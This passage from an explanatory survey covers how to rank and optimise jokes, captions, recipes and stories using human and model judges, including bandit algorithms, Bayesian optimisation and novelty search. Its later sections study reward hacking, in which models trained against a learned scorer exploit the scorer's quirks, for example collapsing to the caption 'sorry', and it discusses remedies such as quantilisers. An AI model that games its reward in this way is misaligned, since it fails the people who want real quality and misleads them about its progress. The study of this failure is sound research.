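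Modelling the judges individually avoids this problem. The model receives the judge's identity along with the text and predicts that judge's verdict. The developer then chooses a *jury* that suits the purpose, a set of modelled judges whose predicted verdicts decide the result. Suppose the model predicts that 80% of a magazine's regular readers would prefer caption A to caption B, but only 30% of new readers would. A jury with six of each would give A 55% of the votes on average, and a jury with three regulars and nine new readers would give it 42.5%. Ordinary training also weights the judges, with the most weight going to whoever supplied the most votes.

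A simulated jury is only as good as its models of individual judges. Zhou and colleagues' results with personas and Goree and colleagues' demographic data both suggest that a few facts about a person reveal little about their taste. Abe and colleagues' results are more promising, but their method needed hundreds of ratings from each person. Even with that much data, a predicted vote can differ from the judge's actual vote, and the judge's taste may have changed since the model was trained.

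### Forecasting without a definition

Zhou and colleagues trained a model to predict what the crowd would find funny, using pairs and the crowd's preferences but no definition of "funny" and no explanations. It reached 79.4% accuracy on the easy test, which supports learning rankings from human judges. Adding explanations raised accuracy by three points. But when Fein and colleagues trained story scorers to write out their reasoning before choosing, accuracy fell from 78% to 72%.

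The SemEval results are mixed evidence on whether humour depends too much on context for any learned score to capture it. The Reddit model failed on other jokes, as we would expect if humour does depend that much on context. But the paid assessors' model scored 72% and 66% on collections it had not trained on, so at least part of what it learned applies more widely.

A model can predict people's judgements without using the same criterion they do. In the card game, always choosing the most popular card matched human players' choices slightly more often than any of the five language models did. That rule uses no information about why a card is funny or whether it fits the sentence.

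## Searching with people as the measure

Playing the most popular card is easy once thousands of rounds have shown which card that is. But when 6,000 new captions arrive, nobody has voted on any of them, and a model trained on other people's votes may not work for this audience. Visitors therefore have to rate captions, and each rating uses up some of their patience, so the problem is to find a good option with as few ratings as possible.

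### Which caption to show next

The New Yorker's caption contest treats choosing which caption to have rated next as a *multi-armed bandit problem*, named after slot machines. A gambler facing machines with unknown payouts must divide a limited number of pulls between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might be better. In the contest, each caption is a machine and each rating from 1 to 3 is a payout.

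The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues describe is a version of *upper confidence bound*, or UCB. For each caption it keeps the average rating μ and the number of ratings N, and computes

score = μ + √(2 ln(4N²) / N)

The second term is a margin of uncertainty, which shrinks as ratings come in. The algorithm shows the next visitor the caption with the highest score, updates that caption's average and margin, and repeats. Suppose three captions stand like this:

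| Caption | Ratings so far | Average | Margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1.80 | 0.35 | 2.15 |
| B | 50 | 1.50 | 0.61 | 2.11 |
| C | 10 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 2.19 |

The algorithm shows C, which has the worst average but the highest score because ten ratings are weak evidence. If the next visitor finds C funny, its score rises to 2.33 and it stays on the screen. If the next two visitors both find it unfunny, its score falls to 2.11 and the algorithm shows A next.

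This is why the top 5% of captions average 821 ratings each and the bottom half only 85. Each group gets roughly a third of all ratings, although the bottom half has ten times as many captions. An even split would give every caption about 129 ratings, which would make the standard error for a top caption about two and a half times as large. Showing the better captions more often also keeps visitors interested, since most entries aren't funny.

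A caption can drop out permanently after a run of bad luck, because its margin depends only on its own ratings. If the leader's average stays at 1.82, a caption whose first 23 ratings are all "unfunny" never returns. This is unlikely to happen to a good caption, since one that 40% of visitors find unfunny will almost never get 23 such ratings in a row. But averages from such a contest tend to be slightly too low, especially for captions with few ratings, because unlucky captions keep their low averages while lucky ones get more ratings, which bring their averages back down.

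Finding the single best caption may also be the wrong goal when editors make the final choice. *Finding All ε-Good Arms in Stochastic Bandits* (2020) proposes looking for every caption close to the best. In one week of March 2016, only eight captions were rated within 20% of the top one, but the following week 187 were. The second week had more because its best caption was not far ahead of the rest, not because its captions were funnier. Fewer than one in a thousand of them averaged 1.5 or more. A fixed shortlist of 50 would have been too long for the first week and too short for the second.

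### Duels

When visitors compare two jokes instead of rating one, the task becomes a *duelling bandit* problem. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the algorithms. Typically, the program picks a pair, records the winner, and keeps a margin of uncertainty around each joke's share of wins against each other joke. Once the whole margin is above one half, the program can treat that joke as the better of the two. Close pairs need many more votes. With a common formula for the margin and 95% confidence, it takes about 184 votes to show that a joke with 60% of the votes is ahead, and about 18,400 for a joke with 51%.

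A magazine that only needs a winner can try to use few votes, but an app that entertains people while it learns must also limit how often it shows them bad jokes. The usual measure of how bad the jokes shown are is *regret*. If the best joke would beat the two on the screen 60% and 80% of the time, those rates exceed an even split by 0.1 and 0.3, and the regret for that duel is the average, 0.2. Pitting the best joke against itself gives zero regret, but the vote then provides no information about which jokes are better.

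All this presupposes that there is a best joke. Most research on duelling bandits assumes a Condorcet winner, according to *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026). Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, checked this assumption on methods for ranking web pages, using simulated users. The chance that a Condorcet winner existed fell rapidly as they added methods. They also give an example with five options, which could just as well be jokes. Each cell shows how often the joke in that row beats the joke in that column:

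| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 75% | 25% | 75% | 2.5% |
| B | 25% | – | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| C | 75% | 25% | – | 40% | 75% |
| D | 25% | 60% | 60% | – | 75% |
| E | 97.5% | 25% | 25% | 25% | – |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. D wins the most contests and has the best average record, so it wins under both the Copeland rule and Borda count. But the maximal lottery, which Dudík and colleagues call a *von Neumann winner*, picks A, B and C with equal probability and never picks D. A joke drawn this way beats D 51.7% of the time. In the preference data that *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) examines, the Copeland and Borda winners overlapped in only about 51% of cases, while the Copeland and von Neumann winners almost always overlapped.

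Even when a Condorcet winner exists, it may be a poor choice. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) gives an example in which one option beats every other 51% of the time, while a second loses narrowly to the first but beats all the rest every time. The second has the highest average win rate, which makes it the Borda winner, and most editors would probably prefer it. Finding it also takes far fewer comparisons. The program can show each joke against random opponents and count each win as a reward, as in an ordinary bandit problem, without settling any 51% contests. However, the Borda winner can change depending on which other options are in the set.

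### Recipes

A bandit algorithm learns about each option separately. This is wasteful when options are made of adjustable parts, since a biscuit with 200 grams of sugar will taste much like one with 205. *Bayesian optimisation* uses such similarities. It fits a Gaussian process, the kind of model used to score puns no judge had seen, and proposes the most promising recipe, for example the one with the largest expected improvement on the current best.

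*Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) adapted the method to comparisons. Its model predicts the chance that any recipe beats any other, and rates each recipe by its average chance of winning. To choose the next pair to compare, the program randomly draws one version of the model that fits the votes so far and takes the recipe that does best in it. It then pairs that recipe with the one against which its chance of winning is most uncertain. This may not be the closest contest. A vote between two equally good recipes is always a coin toss, but after enough votes have shown this, another adds almost no information.

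On a test with about 900 options, this method proposed a good answer after 200 duels, while a bandit algorithm that ignored similarity had still not quite settled after 4,000. The options were points on a mathematical surface with two adjustable parameters, and a formula that matched the model's assumptions decided each duel. The test therefore shows how much using similarity can reduce the number of duels when those assumptions hold, but it doesn't show whether they hold for people. Two parameters is also very few, and *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to problems with many more.

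Google tried Bayesian optimisation with people as the judges, using ratings instead of duels. *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* (Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues, 2017) describes 144 rounds of chocolate chip cookies, 90 in Pittsburgh and 54 in California. In each round an optimiser proposed a recipe, bakers made it, and Google employees scored it. At first the optimiser could vary the salt, sugar, vanilla and chocolate chips. When the recipes began to converge, the team let it vary the butter and egg too, and added orange extract and later cayenne pepper. The team saw little point in refining the amounts further, since the ideal sweetness might depend on how tired and hungry the tasters were.

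Pittsburgh tasters scored each cookie against a control cookie, and each tasting produced about 31 forms. In California the cookies were part of the lunchtime dessert selection, so chefs could veto or edit a recipe before baking about 1,000 of them. People returned only 0.07 ratings per cookie. The best-rated Californian recipe averaged 5.4 out of 7, between "very good" and "excellent". For the same 167 grams of flour, the recipes compare as follows:

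| Recipe | Sugar | Cayenne |
|---|---|---|
| Original Toll House recipe | 315 g | none |
| Pittsburgh, best according to the final model | 262 g | ¼ tsp |
| Pittsburgh, best rated | 108 g | ¼ tsp |
| California, best according to the final model | 90 g | 0.001 tsp |
| California, best rated | 127 g | ⅛ tsp |

The two Pittsburgh recipes are almost identical apart from the sugar, so 90 rounds did not settle how sweet the cookie should be. The Californian model's 90 grams was the lowest amount the optimiser could propose, so the best amount may be lower.

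There is moderate evidence that optimisation improved the cookies. Pittsburgh tasters regularly preferred them to the packaged cookies used as the first control. The team also estimated that the best recipe in California was 1.8 standard deviations better than a random recipe from the permitted ranges. But that estimate comes from the optimiser's own model, and random recipes are a weak comparison because some contain far too much pepper. Tasters also disagreed about cayenne. Kochanski and colleagues call optimising the overall average a limitation of their design and suggest personalising cookies instead.

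### Breeding pictures

Bayesian optimisation needs a list of parameters whose effects are reasonably smooth. *Interactive evolution* requires less. A program shows a person some variants of a picture, the person picks the most appealing ones, and the program mutates and recombines those to make the next generation. The person doesn't have to score the pictures or explain their choices. The idea goes back to a program in Richard Dawkins's 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*, and people have since used it for jazz improvisation, police sketches of faces and industrial design.

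Fatigue limits how long a person can guide the search. In a 2001 review, Hideyuki Takagi put a normal session at 10 to 20 generations per person, which is often too few to produce anything remarkable. Pooling many people's votes spreads the work, but Secretan, Beato and colleagues point out in *Picbreeder* (2011) that the voters' preferences conflict and the results tend to be mediocre.

Their website, Picbreeder, avoided the conflict by letting anyone take a picture that somebody else had published and breed it in a different direction, so users never had to agree. A small network of mathematical functions produces each picture by computing the brightness or colour of every point from its position. Mutations add functions and connections, so pictures can become more complex over time. Users published over 7,000 images from about 140,000 generations, or around 20 generations per image. The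 best-known image, a skull, took 74 generations, several times as many as one person would normally sit through. Secretan and colleagues admit that most visitors showed little interest in breeding pictures and that the results could not compete with the work of expert designers.

### The case against fixed objectives

Kenneth Stanley, one of Picbreeder's creators, was breeding a picture of an alien face when its eyes moved down and began to look like the wheels of a car. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts how this led to *novelty search*, an algorithm that has no target and keeps whatever differs most from what it has already found. Joel Lehman and Stanley defend it in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*. Their argument against fixed objectives runs roughly as follows:

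1. A search can reach a complex result only through a series of intermediate steps.
2. Those steps often do not resemble the result.
3. A search with a fixed objective keeps the candidates that come closest to the objective and discards the rest.
4. So it tends to discard the steps it needs, and the more ambitious the objective, the worse this gets.

The Skull's ancestors, which looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, illustrate the second premise. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested the conclusion by using six Picbreeder images as targets. They kept the same evolutionary software but replaced the human user with a measure of similarity to the target. They ran each search 20 times for up to 30,000 generations.

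| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

A run could examine 4.5 million candidates, at 150 images per generation. The users who bred the Skull chose from 15 images at a time, so they saw about 1,100 along its line of descent. Even the successful runs produced needlessly complicated networks, because they matched the target piece by piece.

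One objection is that the similarity measure was too crude because it compared the images point by point. Woolley and Stanley reply that a better measure would have given the early ancestors even lower scores, since they looked nothing like the target. That holds for measures of overall resemblance, but it is less clear for a measure that rewarded, say, symmetry, which a skull and a doughnut share.

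A more serious problem is that Woolley and Stanley chose the targets afterwards, from the thousands of images that Picbreeder's users had already found. They themselves call it virtually impossible for a person to re-evolve one of these images, the Skull, from scratch. The experiment therefore shows how hard it is to hit one particular image, whereas in a caption contest any caption that is funny enough will do. Results from mazes are more relevant here, because novelty search and the search with an objective had the same task. A program rewarded for getting closer to the exit can get stuck in a dead end near it, and Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search solved such mazes more often and faster.

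Critics can also reply that Picbreeder always relied on judgement, because people selected images at every step. An objective function could in principle score each image by how much it appeals to the current user, and Picbreeder's search followed something like that score. Defenders accept that individual users had preferences and sometimes goals, but deny that the site as a whole had a goal. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a user whose egg turned into a teapot, and who could then start breeding teapots. The critics' reply doesn't weaken the argument against distant targets, but it undermines any use of Picbreeder to show that search can do without a measure of quality. Novelty alone would be a poor guide for jokes, since most strings of words that nobody has written before are nonsense.

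Earle, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, tested what the human choices contributed by having an AI model, Gemini 2.5, choose the images instead. Their project page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, compares how widely the images spread over a space of visual features. The human collection scored 0.681, the AI's 0.614 in the default setting, and a collection bred by random choice 0.612. Dividing the work among 1,000 AI agents raised the AI's score to 0.665. On a measure of how well the images covered a list of everyday objects, random choice did worse than every AI setting but one, so selection helped produce recognisable images. But the AI's taste could also become narrow, and in one run every image it rated highest showed the lid of a drinks can.

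### Keeping the best of each kind

*Quality-diversity search* is a compromise between searching for novelty and optimising a fixed objective. The developer divides the possible jokes into niches by features such as topic and length. The program varies the jokes it has and keeps the best one found so far in each niche. A mediocre joke about tax can survive because it is the best tax joke so far, and a later variation on it may be excellent, perhaps in a different niche. For the cookies, the method could have kept the best recipe with cayenne and the best without, instead of one recipe for the average taster.

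In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), Herbie Bradley, Andrew Dai and colleagues used the method for opinion pieces, short stories and poems. A language model wrote the variations, judged their quality and sorted them into niches, for instance by placing a story on a scale from horror to romance. By the model's own ratings, the search filled more of the niches with good texts than comparable searches that didn't use niches. Human readers agreed reasonably well with those ratings, so the result doesn't rest only on the model's judgement of its own work. The researchers still had to decide which differences between texts were worth preserving. Filling the niches also took thousands of judgements, far more than a person would give in Takagi's 10 to 20 generations, so the model did most of the judging.

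## What happens when a learned score is maximised

A search can use a model to score thousands of candidate jokes, but the score is only a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for how people would judge them. Developers usually test the model on jokes that people wrote to amuse each other, whereas a search picks or produces jokes because they score well. *Over-optimisation* means optimising a proxy so far that what it stands for stops improving or gets worse.

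### Picking the errors

Suppose a caption's score is its real appeal plus a random error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. The highest-scoring of 100 captions is then probably both good and lucky. On average, half of its lead over an ordinary caption is error, so its score overstates its appeal. It is still usually well above average, and the top scorer among 1,000 would usually be better.

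Rare, large errors do more damage. Suppose one caption in a thousand has a quirk that earns it the top score, although its appeal is only average. The last column gives appeal in standard deviations above the average caption.

| Captions to choose from | Chance that at least one has the quirk | Average appeal of the top-scoring caption |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 |
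| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

Every row uses the same scorer, but beyond some point a longer search finds worse captions. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the problem, because only about one pair in 500 contains a caption with the quirk.

Training can make this worse. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes captions, the scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A model that produces the quirk once by chance can learn to produce it every time. Its captions also drift away from the ones people voted on, so those votes provide less and less evidence for scoring them.

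### What the score leaves out

A proxy can also do harm by omitting something, even if it has no random error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyses this case with a model in which a person cares about several qualities that compete for limited resources, and an optimiser maximises a proxy that counts only some of them.

Suppose a speechwriter has ten hours, and each hour adds one point of surprise or one point of warmth. The speech's value to its audience is √surprise + √warmth, but the proxy counts only surprise. The writer has spent four hours on each.

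| Stage | Surprise | Warmth | Value to the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimising | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| The two spare hours go to surprise | 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| Two hours move from warmth to surprise | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| All ten hours go to surprise | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The proxy rises at every stage. The speech gets better for the audience while there are spare hours to use, then gets worse, and ends up worse than it would have been without any optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which the value falls without limit. That can't happen here, because warmth can't fall below zero, so the square root can't either.

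The result assumes that the qualities compete, which is plausible for a one-line caption with room for one idea, but less so if the wording that makes a joke surprising also makes it warm. It also assumes diminishing returns. If the value were simply surprise plus warmth, it would rise from 8 to 10 and stay there, so ignoring warmth would do no harm. Finally, it assumes that the proxy stays fixed while the optimiser keeps going. The paper shows that people can do better by updating the proxy over time, or by also penalising changes to things the proxy leaves out.

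The argument matters for rubrics because an optimiser may still be able to destroy a quality that adds little to predictions. Written criteria captured about 85% of the recoverable signal in joke upvotes, but that figure comes from jokes that weren't written to score well on the criteria.

### How far is too far

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every output would have cost too much, so they used one large preference model instead and treated its judgements as correct. They trained other models on those judgements to serve as proxies, then optimised against each proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the large model's.

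They found that the "true" score first rose and then fell, following simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised outputs have moved from the original model's. The gain in the true score was roughly

d(α − βd) for picking the best of n outputs
d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy. When picking the best of n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at d = α/β. Proxies that were larger or had more training data allowed larger gains. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, a common safeguard, gave no better true score at a given distance. It worked much like stopping early.

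Picking the best output from a batch is a mild form of optimisation. For the best of n outputs, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so its square root, d, is about 1.7 for 50 outputs and only 2.4 for 1,000. Reinforcement learning can produce much larger divergences.

The simulated people in this experiment were more consistent than real ones, and the models are now old, but researchers have since seen the same pattern elsewhere. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found a similar decline with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the writer on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, without a separate scorer. In the paper's own experiments with short fiction, a model trained against a fixed rubric kept scoring higher on it, but its win rate against the original model did not consistently improve.

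### Captions written for a score

Zhang and colleagues tried several of these methods on New Yorker captions in 2024. Their scorer ranked 74% of caption pairs correctly when the two captions had clearly different ratings. The writer was Mistral 7B, a small open language model. For each of 91 cartoons, they compared ten of its captions with ten human ones from various points in the ranking:

| Method | Beats human top ten | Beats ranks 200–209 | Beats ranks 1,000–1,009 | Beats median entries | Best caption beats best median entry |
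|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.0% | 8.8% | 11.5% | 25.8% | 12.6% |
| Ten highest-scoring of 50 | 6.6% | 16.5% | 21.4% | 35.7% | 10.4% |
| Trained to imitate human captions | 3.9% | 4.4% | 7.1% | 14.3% | 8.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on the score | 8.8% | 9.3% | 11.5% | 24.7% | 13.2% |
| DPO | 9.3% | 13.7% | 17.6% | 31.3% | 30.2% |

Choosing captions by score improved the group as a whole but not its best caption. The scorer could apparently filter out bad captions but not identify an excellent one. Reinforcement learning on the same score produced little improvement in the group as a whole. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the scorer works on ordinary captions but makes mistakes on the unfamiliar ones that training produces, since a small change of wording can ruin a joke.

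Their record of the training run shows the divergence directly:

| Training step | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the scorer | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.259 |
| Win rate against median entries | 17.0% | 24.7% | 16.5% | 9.9% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

Between steps 10 and 50, the scorer's rating rose about tenfold while the win rate fell by four fifths. The 24.7% in the first table comes from step 10, the best point in the run. Training needed a simpler prompt, which lowered the starting win rate from 25.8% to 17.0%, so reinforcement learning did help briefly. The lower starting point also put it at some disadvantage in the comparison with the other methods.

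Versions of GPT-4 judged all these contests, and no person judged the Mistral captions. The version that compared whole groups of captions could tell the human top ten from those ranked 1,000–1,009 in 77.5% of contests. That accuracy makes its results credible for a fall from 24.7% to 4.9%, but less so for the gap between 25.8% and 35.7%, which is a difference of nine cartoons out of 91.

### The Chalmers thesis

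In a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, Lange (2026) repeated the attempt with a newer model and asked people to judge the results. Lange first trained the caption-writing model, Qwen3-4B, on the top tenth of human captions. Lange trained the scorer on pairs of captions, and it ranked 65% of pairs correctly on cartoons that were not in its training data.

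Lange added a second reward, based on incongruity theory, to encourage captions that were surprising but relevant. It favoured captions to which a language model assigned a low probability given the cartoon, but from which the model could still infer what the cartoon showed.

Cautious training barely changed the model. The average humour score went from 0.847 to 0.848, and over 70% of the captions for the validation cartoons were identical to those from before reinforcement learning. With larger training steps, the humour score rose to as much as 1.093, but the model gave all 44 validation cartoons the same caption. Depending on the run, this was "sorry", the word "myth" repeated, or blank space. The second reward made this collapse happen sooner.

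To check that the training method worked, Lange rewarded captions for reaching a minimum length, and the model learned to write captions that did. Two other training methods did no better. Lange also tried to repair the scorer by adding junk captions, marked as worthless, to its training data. The scorer learned to recognise that junk almost perfectly, but its accuracy on human captions fell from 81% to 62%, and it still rated strings of "sorry" above real captions.

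In the human study, 46 people ranked three captions for each of 20 cartoons, for a total of 920 rankings. One caption came from the top tenth of human entries, one from the model before reinforcement learning, and one from the model after it.

| Caption | Ranked first |
|---|---|
| Human | 66.4% |
| Model before reinforcement learning | 18.9% |
| Model after reinforcement learning | 14.7% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the earlier model's caption 51.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split. The study therefore found no gain, but a large one was unlikely because Lange tested the cautious version, which had barely changed. The collapse is better evidence of over-optimisation, because "sorry" is clearly a bad caption for 44 different cartoons, even without a panel to judge it.

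Lange concludes that the scorer responded to incongruity whether or not anything resolved it. The clearest examples come from a second task, which is to make a news headline funny by changing one word. One edit changed "Florida politics" to "tree politics" in a headline about Puerto Rican migration. People rated it 0.4 out of 3, while the scorer rated it 2.94. In another headline, the edit had a butler bring Donald Trump a comb instead of a Coke. People, who knew the jokes about Trump's hair, rated it 2.6, while the scorer rated it 0.23.

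This diagnosis is plausible but has little evidence behind it. Lange chose these examples from the scorer's 25 largest errors, and the headline scorer ranked only 57% of pairs correctly, so it had learned little. The caption scorer's mistakes look more like a bias towards conventional style. One cartoon showed hunters camped on a mammoth's back, like parasites on its skin. People preferred the caption "Pachydermatologists", but the scorer gave a higher score to "I prefer it to the spray." It also scored captions lower for containing an @ sign, which usually came before the author's name. When Lange deleted the sign and the name, 70.5% of those captions scored higher.

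### Writers that improved

Other work from 2026 reports real gains from training writing models against a score. Motwani and colleagues started from the same model as Lange, Qwen3-4B, but trained it to write short fiction. A frozen copy of the model compares each new story with others written to the same prompt, and the reward is the share of comparisons the story wins. The method starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest, so when the fifth arrives, it counts for 1/2 and the other four for 1/8 each. This changes the reward by the time the writing model has begun to exploit one criterion.

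With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the trained model's stories beat the original model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for training with a fixed rubric. Human evaluators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The trained model also kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. This is strong evidence against the idea that optimising for a model's judgement always ruins the writing. However, the fixed rubric also used absolute scores instead of comparisons, so the difference between the two win rates does not show how much the changing criteria contributed.

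*Rewarding Creativity* compares a plain scorer with one that writes out its reasons before choosing the better of two story continuations. The explaining scorer agreed with professional screenwriters on 68.3% of pairs, and the plain one on 54.1%. On 300 prompts, human annotators preferred stories from the model trained with the explaining scorer to those from its starting point 72.4% of the time, and the reverse 17.5% of the time, with the rest ties. When both scorers were used to train models in the same way, the model trained with the explaining scorer won 62.7% of comparisons with the other.

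Explanations do not always help, since Fein and colleagues' story scorers became less accurate when they had to reason first. The plain scorer was also a weak baseline, barely better than chance. But the human judgements suggest that improving the score improved the stories, as we would expect from Gao and colleagues' results.

*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) gives every writing request its own rubric. A larger model proposes 15 to 20 criteria, merges them into five to eight, and describes what each level of performance looks like. The writing model receives the rubric before it starts, and the same rubric determines its reward. Four human experts rated the results without knowing which model had written them. Their average rating rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller writing model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the larger writing model.

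The experts used the same criteria and scale as the model judges in the study, so their scores measured how well the texts met stated requirements, which is not quite the same as how enjoyable they were to read. Reinforcement learning accounted for only part of the improvement. Training the smaller writing model to imitate good examples with their rubrics raised its score on a model-scored benchmark from 0.681 to 0.816, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.863. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also reports improving a model's text through reinforcement learning, using rubrics aligned with human experts.

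None of these experiments trained a model to write jokes. A judge can assess many things in a story, such as pacing, dialogue and consistency, and a writer can improve several of them without breaking the rest, whereas a caption may depend on one word. The starting points also differed, because Lange's model had already learned from the best tenth of human captions. That left less room for easy gains, and it meant the scorer had to rank good captions, which it was least able to do. The positive results show that a score can improve a writer for a long time when there is a lot to improve, but not that it can find an excellent joke among good ones.

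### The same jokes again

A score for single jokes also doesn't account for what the audience has already heard. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times, and more than 90% of the answers were versions of the same 25 jokes. Today's models are very different, but the incentive to repeat jokes remains, because a system that maximises the score should tell the highest-scoring joke every time.

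The judges' own tastes can add to the problem. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) argues that people who compare answers slightly favour familiar text, and that training amplifies this preference. Suppose the learned score of a joke is

quality + α ln p

where p is the chance that the original model would tell that joke and α is the strength of the judges' liking for the familiar. Training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the original model. The ideal result of such training tells each joke with a probability proportional to

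p^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality/β)

Suppose three jokes are equally good and the original model tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 3, and the trained model tells them 78%, 17% and 5% of the time. The judges liked the most familiar joke only a little more, but the other two jokes' combined share fell from 50% to 22%. Better judges would help in this case, because the original proportions would remain if α were zero.

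Different models also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. In the card game that Fettach and colleagues used, models agreed with one another more often than with human players. Someone bored with one model's jokes may therefore find another model's jokes much the same.

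Training can increase variety. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the ten captions for each cartoon differed in meaning. The figure was about 0.75 for human captions and 0.53 for the original Mistral model. Reinforcement learning raised the model's figure to 0.60 and DPO raised it to 0.71, while choosing the highest-scoring captions lowered it to 0.49. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DPO did well because its training pairs contained many different human captions for each cartoon. The reinforcement learning figure presumably comes from a run they stopped early, before the worst of the decline.

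The training data in Lange's headline experiment included many successful jokes about Trump's hair. Every version of the model replaced "attack" with "toupee" in a headline about police preventing a terrorist attack, and the scorer rated the absurd result highly. Adding a reward for surprise reduced the number of different words the model used. The model could earn that reward by repeating words that are improbable in almost any headline.

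Quality-diversity search preserves variety by keeping the best option of each kind. Motwani and colleagues' changing criteria may also help preserve it. Their model kept more of its *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable its writing is, under these criteria than under the fixed rubric, with a ratio of 0.93 compared with 0.73.

### Stopping early

The simplest remedy for over-optimisation is to stop before the decline. In Zhang and colleagues' run, the model won 24.7% of contests at step 10 but only 4.9% at step 50. The score was still rising at step 50, so deciding when to stop requires another measure of quality. If a second model provides that measure, it may miss the same flaws as the scorer.

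Li and colleagues use this kind of outside check for an AI agent that writes tests meant to be difficult for other AI models. The agent could succeed by making the tests impossible, so separate judges check whether each test is fair and feasible. Models whose results the agent never sees also take each test. A caption developer could likewise keep one panel of readers out of training and use it only to decide when to stop training.

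Stopping optimisation at the best possible moment limits the damage from a flawed scorer but doesn't correct the flaw, so it still misses any gains a better scorer would have made possible.

### Choosing at random among good options

Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper *Quantilizers* proposes replacing the maximiser with a *quantiliser*, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of what some trusted source would produce. The quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times the trusted source's, whatever form the harm takes.

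In the earlier example, one caption in a thousand had a quirk that earned it the top score:

| Choose at random from | Chance of picking a caption with the quirk | Average appeal |
|---|---|---|
| The top 10% | 1% | 1.23 |
| The top 1% | 10% | 1.72 |
| The top 0.1% | 100% | 0.00 |

Choosing at random from the top 1% does better than picking the single highest score from any of the four batches in the first table, and it also produces variety. Zhang and colleagues' selection of ten captions out of 50 was close to a quantiliser with q at 20%, which may be one reason it held up better than reinforcement learning.

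Choosing q is difficult, though, because the best value depends on how common the quirks are, and nobody knows that in advance. A quantiliser is also limited by the model it samples from. If that model writes one brilliant caption in a million, a quantiliser with q at 1% will almost never pick it. This is acceptable for a chatbot that tells jokes all day, but a serious drawback in a contest to find the best caption.

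### Asking people again

A developer can also collect new human verdicts on the captions that training produces, retrain the scorer on them, and continue training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend this kind of updating, and it addresses the cause of the problem, because people would quickly vote down "sorry". Lange's failed repair used invented junk, which taught the scorer to recognise that particular junk. Verdicts on the model's own output would at least cover the mistakes it was currently making.

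Collecting human votes takes a lot of people's attention. With the usual 95% margin of error, it takes about 92 votes to establish that one caption beats another if it wins 60% of them, which is half of what the more cautious formula for duelling bandits requires. Checking a model five times during training would take about 460 votes, half as many as all the rankings in Lange's study, and each check would detect only a fairly large change. Improvements also get smaller as the captions get better, so the scorer learns less from each new verdict. Motwani and colleagues avoid collecting these votes by changing the criteria while keeping the same model judge. That stops the writer from settling on one criterion, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes under all of them.

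### Leaving the utility fuzzy

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed leaving fuzzy utilities fuzzy instead of replacing them with one exact formula. He argues that an exact formula settles questions the person never settled, and a strong optimiser will exploit those arbitrary details. One way to apply this is to keep every reasonable version of the score and judge each option by the lowest score it gets from any of them.

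For the editor who gave surprise a weight between 0.3 and 0.7, this rule picks joke D because it scores 5.5 at every weight. The surprising joke A and the warm joke B can each fall to 4.8. An optimiser can't gain much by increasing surprise alone, because the result will score poorly when the weights favour warmth.

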